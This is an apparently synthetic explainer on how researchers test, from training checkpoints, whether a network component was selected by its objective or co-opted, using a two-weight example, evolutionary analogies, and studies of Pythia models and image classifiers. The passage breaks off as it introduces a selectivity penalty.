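# Training-history tests of whether a neural network component was selected by its objective

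## What the tests ask, with a two-weight example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts the weights at random values and adjusts them over thousands or millions of small steps to improve the network's performance on its task. Researchers who examine the trained network often find a component with a recognisable job. A component is any part one can point to, such as a single neuron, a direction in the network's internal activity, or a circuit of several such pieces. The standard check on the job is endpoint ablation, which means deleting the component from the trained network and measuring how far performance falls.

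Endpoint ablation shows whether the trained network depends on a component, but not why the component is there. Training may have built it because it helped, or it may have formed for an unrelated reason and the rest of the network may have come to depend on it later. Training-history tests are meant to distinguish these two histories. Some measure when the component forms during training and when the network starts using it. Others suppress the component or hold it fixed while the network learns. Researchers can also retrain the network from scratch with a different architecture or objective, or trace changes in the weights back to their causes.

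### How training moves a weight

Training scores a network by its loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example of someone who likes coffee with cream and something else, where a good model assigns a high probability to "sugar". Training lowers the average loss over a very large amount of text.

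The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. A slope gives how fast the loss would rise if that one weight went up a little and all the others stayed put. The optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into changes. The plainest one, stochastic gradient descent, computes the slopes on a small random batch of examples and moves every weight a short step downhill. (Popular alternatives such as Adam also rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes.) Many recipes add weight decay, a steady shrinking of all weights towards zero, so that a weight with nothing else to hold it up slowly fades. Put together, one step looks like this:

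new weight = old weight − η × (slope + λ × old weight)

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

Many of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token of its input, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, the stream after layer ℓ is

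h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ

where h_0 encodes the input tokens, MLP_k is a block that works on each position separately, and Attn_k is the joint output of the layer's attention heads. An attention head works out, for each position in the text, how much weight to give to the other positions it can see, and carries information over from the ones that score high.

Because the terms are added, a researcher can remove one head's term from the sum and keep the rest, which makes ablation convenient. The addition also lets any later layer read whatever an earlier layer wrote, including output that no later layer used when it first appeared.

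### Spandrels, sutures and feathers

Evolutionary biologists ran into the same problem decades ago. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, began with the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Setting a dome on rounded arches leaves four tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels. Each contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a river, which fits so neatly that a visitor might suppose the space was made for the picture. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of making the same mistake with animals, by finding a use for a trait and assuming that the trait exists because of that use. They also objected that when one adaptive story failed, biologists tended to try another, so no observation could ever count against adaptive explanation in general.

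In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) introduced the term "exaptation" for a feature that is useful now but arose for another role, or for none. They reserved "adaptation" for a feature that selection built for its present role. One of their examples comes from Darwin. The open seams between the skull bones of a young mammal help it through the birth canal, and may be indispensable for that. If they are, an ablation experiment that closed the seams would give a strongly positive result, because birth would fail. But young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have the seams too. Darwin therefore concluded that the seams come from the way skulls grow, and that mammals took advantage of them.

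The vocabulary has four terms when applied to networks. A component is *adaptive* if it took its form because the gradient of the loss favored an effect it has. It is *co-opted* if it formed for another reason and parts that the network learned later came to use it. A *by-product* formed as a side effect of something else. This term describes only the component's origin, so a by-product may be useless or may also be co-opted. A *vestigial* component was useful earlier in training and remains although it is now of little use.

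A component can arise for one reason and persist for another, which causes much of the difficulty. Gould and Vrba describe a possible history of feathers in which they first kept animals warm, then helped them catch insects, and only then served for flight. Once birds were flying, selection improved the feathers for flight. The basic design was an exaptation, and the improvements were secondary adaptations. The same sequence follows from the arithmetic of a network. While no later part uses a component's output, the loss does not depend on the component, so the slopes of the loss with respect to its weights are zero. Once a later weight starts to use that output, the slopes become nonzero and the optimizer begins to reshape the component for its new use. A researcher who looks only at the end of training will find a component that the loss steadily supports and that fits its job well. This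 correctly describes why the component persists but leaves its origin open.

### Evidence from one network and evidence from its past

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change over training, criticized interpretability methods that examine a model's final state and ignore how it got there. She proposed running the same analysis on several intermediate checkpoints to see whether the explanation still holds.

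Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* classifies evidence by whether it comes from the finished thing ("atemporal") or from its development, and by whether it is observational, correlational or causal. The prinia is a small African bird whose eggs carry swirls and speckles that differ from one bird to the next. Naturalists first thought the markings were camouflage, relying only on the atemporal observation that the eggs look like the nest. The rival idea was that the markings let a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Atemporal correlation supports this idea, since egg markings are more distinctive to the individual in the parasite's favourite hosts than in other birds. Developmental observation supports it too, since eggs are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where parasites have a long history, than in Europe, where the history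 is shorter. The best evidence, which is close to a developmental experiment, comes from a host species that spread to an island without parasites and whose eggs lost their intricate markings over generations.

For networks, correlation across seeds and endpoint ablation are both atemporal tests, but only ablation is causal. Saphra's own worked example, which concerns some grammar-following attention heads in the language model BERT, goes further and includes interference with training. Endpoint ablation is stronger than observation, but Saphra describes how it can mislead in two ways. A component may have lost its function long ago but be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that shutting off a neuron may ruin a model's French only because the neuron interacts strongly with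 the rest of the model. Removing a component may also do no damage at the end of training even though the network could never have got there without it, much as webbing for gliding may have to come before wings.

"Developmental and causal" covers two different experiments. In the first, a researcher ablates a component in each saved checkpoint. This measures reliance (how much worse the network does without the component) at each checkpoint but leaves the training run unchanged. Trott describes doing this with attention heads that attend from an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". Removing the heads did no harm early in training, before the model could tell the meanings apart, but did harm later. In the second, the researcher changes the training itself and observes what develops instead. Barez and colleagues insist that ablating a head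 in the final model shows only that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Showing that requires intervening on the formation. A common design is the forked run, in which several training runs continue from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor.

Reliance can even change sign during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows language models through a period of training in which their accuracy on a task drops below chance. At the lowest point, a computation that copies repeated names already hurts performance, while the computation that suppresses it, which matters a great deal in the mature model, is still weak. The final checkpoint does not reveal this sequence. Transplanting the mature suppressor's weights into the early model moved its behaviour part of the way towards that of the mature model.

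### What "selected" means for a single network

Natural selection works on populations, but a training run has one network, which doesn't reproduce, so "selected" may be only a figure of speech.

In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) defends a demanding philosophical version of the idea, in which a trait's function is whatever activity caused it to reproduce or persist better than its rivals. Copying isn't necessary; a group of neurons in a brain can acquire a function by outlasting another group because of what it does. But Garson still requires a population, meaning a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances. This requirement avoids the conclusion that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion just because hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones.

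Selection can be applied to a neural network in two ways. The first finds a population inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as abundant initial variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce the error and diminishes the rest. The second doesn't need a population. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) requires only that a system's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that each state resembles the recent ones in how long it lasts. A combination lock with 23 letter wheels illustrates this. Guessing all the letters afresh once a second would take about 10^25 years to hit a given phrase, but keeping each wheel that comes up right reduces this to about ten minutes, with only one lock and no offspring.

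Neural networks are among Arthur's examples, but the fit is imperfect because training moves weights in the direction of lower loss, whereas mutations are random. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls this difference the crucial disanalogy, though it takes the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in lowering the loss.

For the tests, a plainer meaning is enough, and it needs neither a population nor randomness. By the chain rule of calculus,

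slope on a component's weight = (response of the loss to the component's output) × (response of that output to the weight)

The first factor is a sum over everything downstream that uses the output. Training selected a component *for* an effect if the gradients that shaped its weights passed through that effect, so that the weights would have changed differently had the effect made no difference to the loss. An experimenter can test this causal claim by blocking the effect and training again, which ornithologists cannot do with the evolution of birds.

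A slope depends on how a component affects the loss at the current step, so gradient descent can't build a component for a use that arises only ten thousand steps later. Gould and Vrba make the same objection to the theory that repetitive DNA exists because spare copies will be useful in later evolution. If a component exists before it has a particular use, something other than that use must explain why it exists.

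### Two weights, three histories

The smallest network that shows all of this has two weights. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so the output is a·b·x, and the target is x itself. If x is always 1 or −1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

Any pair with ab = 1 solves the task. Let a be the component under study and b the later part that reads it, and start at a = 0.5, b = 0. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights move according to

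da/dt = (1 − ab)·b
db/dt = (1 − ab)·a

The loss pushes each weight by the remaining error times the other weight. At the start b is zero, so the push on a is zero, while the push on b is 0.5. The component is at half strength because it was initialized that way.

We can now train the network in two ways. In the first, we freeze a at 0.5 and train only b, which rises to 2, where 0.5·b = 1. The component is purely co-opted, since the loss never changed it.

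Second, train both. Multiply the first equation by a and the second by b, and the right-hand sides become equal, so a² and b² grow at the same rate and their difference never changes. It starts at 0.25 and stays there. At the end ab = 1, so b = 1/a, and

a² − 1/a² = 0.25, which gives a² ≈ 1.133, a ≈ 1.064 and b ≈ 0.940

So this a has a mixed past. Its first 0.5 is as accidental as before, and then the loss more than doubled it.

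Endpoint ablation cannot distinguish the two networks. Both have zero loss before the ablation, and setting a to 0 makes the output 0 and the loss 0.5 in both. They also compute exactly the same function, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them either. The weights do differ (0.5 and 2 in one network, 1.064 and 0.940 in the other), but we can't tell from the value 1.064 how much of it was there at the start.

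The weight b has a third history in the same example. It starts at 0, the gradient of the loss acts on it from the first instant, and its entire value of 0.940 comes from that gradient, so it is as adaptive as a weight can be. Setting b to 0 also raises the loss by 0.5.

### The four tests on the two weights

Dating comes first, because it needs only checkpoints. When both weights train, the run passes through these points:

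| b | a | Cost of setting a to 0 | Push of the loss on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.559 | 0.130 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.291 | 0.323 |
| 0.75 | 0.901 | 0.448 | 0.243 |
| 0.940 | 1.064 | 0.500 | 0 |

At the start, ablating *a* has no effect, because *b* is zero and nothing uses *a*. Since *a* exists before the network relies on it, this use can't have produced it. By contrast, *b* and the network's reliance on it grow together from zero. This timing doesn't show what did produce *a*, though. In a real network, a component that precedes its use might be an accident of initialization, a side effect, or an earlier adaptation for some other job.

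A network can have zero reliance on a component at a checkpoint even when the rest of training depends on that component. In the first row, reliance on a is zero, but deleting a at that point and keeping it deleted makes the update to b zero too, so training never starts.

Freezing distinguishes a from b. With a frozen at its starting value, the network still solves the task, but with b frozen at its starting value, the loss stays at 0.5. The network can therefore solve the task without the loss shaping a, but not without it shaping b. Freezing a doesn't show what happens in an ordinary run, where the loss does shape a. It also slows training. Near the solution, the remaining error shrinks at a rate of a² + b² ≈ 2.02 when both weights train, but at a rate of a² = 0.25 when a is frozen, which is about eight times slower. An experimenter who stops both runs after the same number of steps might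 mistake this slowdown for lasting harm.

The result of retraining without a component depends on what else the network contains. In the two-weight network, clamping a to 0 throughout training, which amounts to removing it from the architecture, makes the task impossible. If the network also has a direct path, so that the output is (ab + c)·x with c starting at 0, removing a does no harm because c rises to 1 and does the task alone. When all three weights are trained, both routes reduce the same error, so each leaves less for the other to learn, much as Garson's individuals affect one another's chances. The direct route learns faster at first, and c ends at about 0.740, with ab supplying the other 0.260. (The end point solves c + sinh(2c)/8 = 1.) Ablating a in *this* trained network raises the loss by 0.034, but retraining without a doesn't raise it at all. Both results are correct, because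 ablation tests a network that has divided the work and had no chance to adjust, while retraining tests whether the architecture needed the component.

An experimenter can also remove a component's use while leaving the component itself, as in Darwin's argument from birds and reptiles. Of the variants of retraining, this one bears most directly on origin. If the experimenter holds b at 0, nothing ever reads a, but a still ends at 0.5. Holding a at 0 instead leaves b with nothing to read, and b never appears.

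The three-weight network can produce a vestige too. If we switch on weight decay with λ = 0.01 once the network has solved the task, the decay penalizes the two-weight route ab more than the one-weight route c, so c rises towards 0.99 and ab shrinks. The shrinking is slow. Towards the end, a and b lose only about one part in ten thousand per unit of time, whereas the original fit took a few units in total. For most of this period, the network contains a component that once carried a quarter of the task and now carries hardly any of it.

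Attribution, the last test, divides a weight's final value among the sources that contributed to it. In the run where both weights train without decay, initialization contributed 0.5 of a's final 1.064 and the loss contributed 0.564. For b, initialization contributed 0 and the loss 0.940. No other test measures how much each source contributed when a weight has more than one, and in this example the numbers are exact.

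These figures are exact for one run. The loss could change a only when b was nonzero, and b could grow only because a began at 0.5, so the 0.564 is partly a consequence of the 0.5. If a starts at 0.1, it ends at 1.003, with 0.903 from the loss. If a and b both start at 0, neither changes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out a similar distinction in work that traces behaviour to training examples, in *Position*, which argues that research should turn to why a model developed a behaviour. Estimating what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained is different from analysing the actual run, and researchers often conflate the two. With networks of any size, the choice of seeds is part of the same decision. Averaging over seeds treats the details of a single run as noise, but for a co-opted component those details may be the explanation.

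Weight decay makes the difference between a weight's origin and its persistence visible in the sum. With decay on from the start in the two-weight network, the difference a² − b² shrinks exponentially from 0.25, and both weights settle at √(1 − λ), or 0.995 for λ = 0.01. By then, a's value no longer shows where it began. The loss gradient keeps a from shrinking further by offsetting the decay at each step. If b had been stuck at 0, a would have decayed toward 0. So a arose because of initialization and persists because the network uses it, but a researcher with only the late checkpoints would see evidence only of the use.

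The predictions below are for clear cases and assume that there is no substitute route unless the entry mentions one. A by-product without a use should behave like a co-opted component that the network never starts to rely on.

| Test | Adaptive | Co-opted | Vestigial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint ablation | Performance falls | Performance falls | Little change, or a fall if the component is entangled with others |
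| Dating across checkpoints | Component and reliance grow together | Component comes first, reliance later | Reliance rises and then falls while the component stays |
| Freezing at the starting value | Task fails | Task succeeds, perhaps more slowly | Early learning suffers; the final result suffers little if a later route takes over |
| Retraining without the component | Task fails, unless another route exists | Task fails, unless another route exists | Early learning suffers; the final result is the same or better if a later route takes over |
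| Retraining without the use | Component does not form | Component still forms | Component does not form, if the early use is the one removed |
| Attribution | Loss, through this use, from the start | Another source first; loss through this use only once the use begins | Loss early on, then little except decay |

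## When a representation can be read and when the model uses it: evidence from checkpoints

To date a component, researchers measure at every saved checkpoint whether it exists yet and how much the network relies on it. Each measurement gives a curve over training. The researchers choose a threshold for each curve and compare the dates when the curves reach them. Researchers have ablated class-selective neurons in image classifiers at successive epochs (passes through the training data) in this way, and have compared when syntax-following heads emerge in BERT with when its grammatical ability emerges.

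To find out whether a component exists, researchers often train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a variable from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The variable might be whether a number in the input is even. The weights define a direction in activation space. If the probe succeeds, a researcher can read the variable along that direction, but the network might not.

Different measures of reliance can give different results. A researcher may delete the component, replace it with its average value, or change it slightly, and then measure the effect on the output. In the two-weight network, at the end of the run in which both weights train, raising the weight *a* by 0.1 adds 0.004 to the loss, while deleting it adds 0.5.

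### Probes and pushes in six Pythia models

Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from throughout training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, examined six of them, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and the last step, 143,000. The study used four families of tasks, including prompts with distracting cues and prompts where the right answer conflicted with a strong prior.

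Xun first trained probes to read the target variable and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At every model size, the AUROC was at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations at the same layer:

h → h + λŵ

Here ŵ is the direction scaled to length 1 and λ is the strength of the push. The outcome e is the average change in the answer score, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of its best competitor. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.) Any push disturbs a network somewhat. As a control, Xun pushed along random directions of the same length at the same place and computed

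z = (e − mean effect of random pushes) / (standard deviation of those effects)

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, z lay between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction had no clearly different effect on the output from a random one. Four of the other five scores were negative, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, where pushing towards the right answer moved the output away from it. The fifth was positive (z = 2.49), from the largest model at step 8,000, and was back within the band by step 16,000. If the 48 scores were independent and normally distributed, about two would fall outside the band by chance. Five isn't many more, though chance is a weaker explanation for the negative scores all occurring early in training.

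Meanwhile, the models' own answers improved slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the answer score rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end of training. Xun concludes that a variable can be read from a model's representations long before its representation affects the model's behavior.

The tests that Xun preregistered (fixed in writing before collecting the data) didn't establish this. The first tested whether onset shifts with model size, and the estimated slope was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The second tested whether developmental milestones move in a consistent direction over training. Three model sizes met the rule for a downward trend and three were inconclusive, so there was no majority. One of the three that met the rule did so with an interval that ended about six trillionths below zero. Xun reports both results as indeterminate and rates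 a replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another model family, as weak.

### Readable at step 1,000, and perhaps at step 0

The probes were already at their ceiling at the first checkpoint Xun sampled, which dates the representation only to some point before step 1,000. Pythia's public checkpoints include the untrained network and ten more up to step 512, but Xun sampled none of them and reports no probe of an untrained network.

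An untrained baseline can overturn a result of this kind. Gomezjurado (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained networks to read a number n, written in base 8, and to output n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if it is odd. An earlier version of the paper reported that a probe could read whether n is even from the encoder (the part that processes the input) with 99.7% accuracy by step 2,000. The model's answers took tens of thousands of further steps to become accurate, and Gomezjurado interpreted the early signal as structure the encoder had learned. For the revised version, Gomezjurado ran probes on an untrained encoder and on the bare digits as well:

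| What the probe reads from | Remainder of n divided by 16 | Leading digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare input digits | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Untrained encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Encoder at step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Encoder at step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

In base 8, the last digit determines whether a number is even, and the remainder after division by 16 depends only on that digit and the lowest bit of the one before it. A probe can therefore read both properties from any encoder that keeps the digits separate, whether or not it has been trained. Training improves probe performance only on targets that combine several digits, and even on those the untrained encoder achieves most of the trained encoder's performance.

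Gomezjurado also has a better measure of formation, which freezes the encoder at successive checkpoints and trains a new decoder (the part that writes the answer) on each for 1,000 steps. Decoder accuracy was 0.303 with the encoder from step 2,000, 0.596 with the one from step 50,000 and 0.935 with the one from step 500,000. By this measure, which comes from a single seed, the encoder was still forming long after the parity probe's accuracy had no room left to improve.

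The same could be true of language models. Gomezjurado reports that probes on a randomly initialized Pythia-160M recover these remainders well above chance. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) compares pretrained and untrained language models on geometric relations. For one target, probes scored 0.718 to 0.739 on the pretrained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on the untrained ones, so pretraining added little. For another target, pretraining added 0.174 to 0.220. Xun's targets are contrasts of answer format, which the wording of a prompt might well reveal. Without a probe at step 0, we can't tell which of these two cases they resemble.

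### What a push without effect shows

Xun's null results are about steering, which is the question Xun set out to answer. They say less about reliance.

The push had a fixed length, but the signal it was added to grew during training. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction, which Xun calls headroom, rose from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end. A push of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the natural signal at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. The early pushes may have backfired because they drove the network far outside its usual range. Xun also tried other strengths and found a flat response wherever the standard push had no effect, which partly resolves this concern.

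Xun also divides the effect of a unit push by the headroom, gets at most 0.11% in the final checkpoints of the three largest models, and concludes that later layers use the variable less and less. But growth in the headroom lowers this ratio even if the later layers' use of the variable stays the same. If a unit push changes the score by e and the signal has size C, deleting the signal should change the score by roughly e × C, so reliance should be measured by this product. For the largest model at the end of training, the product is only about 0.005. Xun may therefore be right that later layers rely little on the variable, but the ratio doesn't show it.

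The larger difficulty is that a probe finds the direction that best separates the examples, while later layers may use the variable along another direction or at another position. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what probes can read and what affects the output in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the image patches containing objects influenced the model's output even though probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes could easily read the count from patches that no longer affected the output.

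Removal can also reveal an unexpected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* identifies a direction in Pythia-160M at step 2,000 that shows whether a name has occurred before. The model was using this signal, and it helped on a task with repeated names, even though the model was doing worse than chance and the signal seemed a plausible cause. Subtracting the direction lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230, while subtracting control directions changed almost nothing.

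### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Dating also requires knowing that a component at one checkpoint is the same component at another. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, approach this with a crosscoder, which extends a tool called a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features. Dictionaries trained separately on two checkpoints don't line up. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for all of them. For each token, it takes the activations x_c from every checkpoint c and computes one list of feature strengths,

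f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + bias), summed over the checkpoints

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from that same list, using directions specific to the checkpoint:

x̂_c = D_c f + bias_c

Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. The length of a feature's direction in D_c indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint c.

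For reliance, Bayazit and colleagues used sentence openings with one right and one wrong continuation, such as "The octopi" followed by "have" or "has". Let m be the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the right one. The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the rise in m when the feature is set to zero, so a positive value means the feature was helping. With 16,384 features, separate deletions would be slow, and the researchers estimated the effects from gradients averaged over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. Each checkpoint then gets a share:

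relative indirect effect at c = |IE_c| / Σ |IE_k|, summed over the checkpoints k

Feature 10523 in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Its shares after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training are 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. The model barely relied on it at 1 billion tokens, and its effect at 286 billion was 44% (0.30/0.68) of its effect at 4 billion. Feature 3852, which responds to "man", has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so the model's reliance on it almost disappeared and then returned. The direction lengths could show whether the model still represented this feature at 4 billion tokens without using it, or no longer represented it.

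A feature's presence in the model did not consistently predict how much the model relied on it. Bayazit and colleagues deleted the ten most important features for each task one at a time and compared the damage at pairs of checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio of the damage had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative direction length. The relative indirect effect is itself a gradient-based estimate of a deletion's effect, so its high correlation mainly confirms that the approximation works. The gap between the two correlations was largest early in training. On one agreement task, for the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the correlation was 0.934 for the indirect effect and 0.316 for direction length.

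The crosscoder's first equation limits how well it can date a feature's formation, because it computes feature strengths from all the checkpoints together. A feature may therefore be active because of what the finished model represents, while the early model contains only something correlated with it. The reconstruction also gets worse as training proceeds. Substituting it for the real activations raised the loss by 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 at the three checkpoints. Because the shares use absolute values, they don't distinguish a feature that does harm at 4 billion tokens and helps at 286 billion from one that helps at both.

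### Copying first, suppression later

Such reversals do happen. The task in *Copying Before Suppression* is to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M scored the right name above the other one on only 32% of prompts. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

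The researchers found the attention head whose replacement did the most damage to the finished model, then traced that head back through the checkpoints. In the finished model, the head attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit.

| Training step | Share of attention on the second mention | Direct contribution to the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
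| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

A group of 21 other heads was already copying the repeated name at step 2,000. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their averages over prompts without a repeated name, the logit of the right name rose by 0.80 relative to that of the wrong one. When they changed only the name that the heads read at the first mention, the heads promoted the substituted name instead, which is good evidence that they copy.

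To test whether the missing suppressor explained the errors, the researchers copied the head's weights from the finished model into the same head at step 2,000, changed nothing else and ran the early model normally. Accuracy rose from 0.317 to 0.687. The transplant moved the average logit gap between the two names 35.3% of the way to its value in the finished model, and 67.9% and 40.5% of the way in the 410-million- and one-billion-parameter models. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads moved it −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the way in the three models. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 0.363, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the later one.

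Transplantation tests whether the rest of the network is ready for the component, which the two dating curves do not. Here the network was largely ready. The early layers already supplied enough for the mature head to find the repeated name, and the head's output took effect at once. So the suppressor was not present but unused until later parts of the network learned to use it. Little had to be ready after the head, because it acts on the output almost directly. The result shows what the head's weights can do in the early network, but not why training produced them.

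The copying heads look more like a case of co-option. In the released 160-million-parameter model, they hurt performance on the task at step 2,000 but helped later. Taken alone, this evidence suggests that the heads existed before they had a use.

### What a lag can prove

Co-option predicts that a component forms before the network uses it, but a component that was adaptive all along can leave the same record.

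Checkpoint spacing is one reason the order can be unclear. A component first detected at one checkpoint could have formed at any time since the previous checkpoint, and the same is true of the model's reliance on it. In the table above, the suppressing head's attention jumps between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and the model's accuracy begins to recover in the same interval. Either could have come first, by up to 1,000 steps. The order is clearer in a separately trained model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the transition, which shows harmful copying at step 1,800 and helpful suppression at step 6,000. But step 1,800 was the earliest checkpoint evaluated in that comparison, so the copying could have begun earlier.

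Xun's starting point looks late by this standard. Bayazit and colleagues found that the one-billion-parameter Pythia went from near chance on subject–verb agreement at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. At about 2 million tokens per step, this rise took place between steps 64 and 2,000, where Xun has two checkpoints. Checkpoint labels can also be wrong. Xun discovered that a widely copied version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia had identical weights under different step numbers, and switched to an intact copy. Another report traced the duplication across steps 0 to 6,300. Anyone using the faulty copy to date a component would have seen no development over that period.

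The choice of measure can create an apparent lag even with perfect checkpoints. In the two-weight network, the weight b is wholly adaptive, and the network's reliance on b grows from zero as b does. Suppose a sensitive probe detects b once it reaches a tenth of its final value, while a less sensitive ablation test detects reliance only once deleting b harms performance half as much as it does at the end of training. The probe then detects b at 0.19 units of time, and the ablation test detects reliance at 0.91. b therefore appears to exist for 0.72 units before the network relies on it, although the true lag is zero.

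Xun's comparison is open to this objection. The largest model's AUROC was already at its ceiling when the signal was less than a fiftieth of its final size, because AUROC depends on how cleanly examples separate and barely on the signal's size. If the same representation were dated by headroom, it would still have been forming late in training.

Ablation may also not detect a model's reliance on a component until well after the loss has begun to shape it. When b reaches 0.25 in the two-weight run, deleting a raises the loss by only about a quarter as much as it will at the end, but the gradient on a is already two-thirds of the largest value listed for that run. A researcher whose ablation test missed this small increase would call a unused while training was already selecting it for that use.

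The experiments on the copying heads measure only the heads' effect on the naming task, where repeating a name is a mistake. In ordinary text, a name that has just occurred often occurs again, so a head that copies names could have lowered the training loss from the beginning. If so, the heads were adaptive for predicting ordinary text and were co-opted for the naming task. An effect of zero on one benchmark can't rule this out. Measuring the heads' effect on the training loss at each checkpoint would be a better test, though an average over all text can hide a benefit confined to a few kinds of sentence.

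*Copying Before Suppression* leaves open why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may bring no benefit until some pathway promotes the repeated name, or the order may come from the training data. The researchers propose changing the data, or intervening in training to alter how copying develops, and measuring the effect on suppression.

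## Class-selective neurons in image classifiers: suppression early and late in training

Researchers have already intervened in the training of image classifiers in this way. Many neurons in these networks respond strongly to images of one class and weakly to the rest. The researchers suppressed this property, called class selectivity, both throughout training and from chosen moments onwards.

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. Each layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Researchers count each map as one neuron and use the map's average value as the neuron's activation.

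### Selective neurons that the finished network barely needs

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity with an index modelled on ones from neuroscience:

selectivity index = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the neuron's mean activation on the class that excites it most, and μrest is its mean activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on beds and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that averages 0.03 and 0.01 also scores 0.5, because the index does not depend on how strongly a neuron fires overall. A score of 0 means equal responses to all classes, and 1 means responses to a single class.

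Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero and compared the damage with the index. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, deleting the more selective neurons tended to do less damage (rank correlation −0.428). Most of this relationship came from the early layers, and selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later layers.

But overall accuracy can hide a selective neuron's effect on individual classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) deleted a neuron that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Damage to the worst-hit class is a fairer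 measure, but it too is only weakly related to selectivity. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude, with many highly selective neurons unimportant to any class.

Deleting many neurons together partly avoids the problem, because it can reduce accuracy on many classes at once. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues did this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), using ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, trained from different seeds on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They deleted neurons one after another, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the early and middle layers of the fully trained networks, random deletion did more harm. Deleting the most selective neurons first did more harm only in the last group of layers.

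### A penalty throughout training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether a network needs to learn selectivity at all, which endpoint ablation can't show. They put the index into the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean selectivity index)

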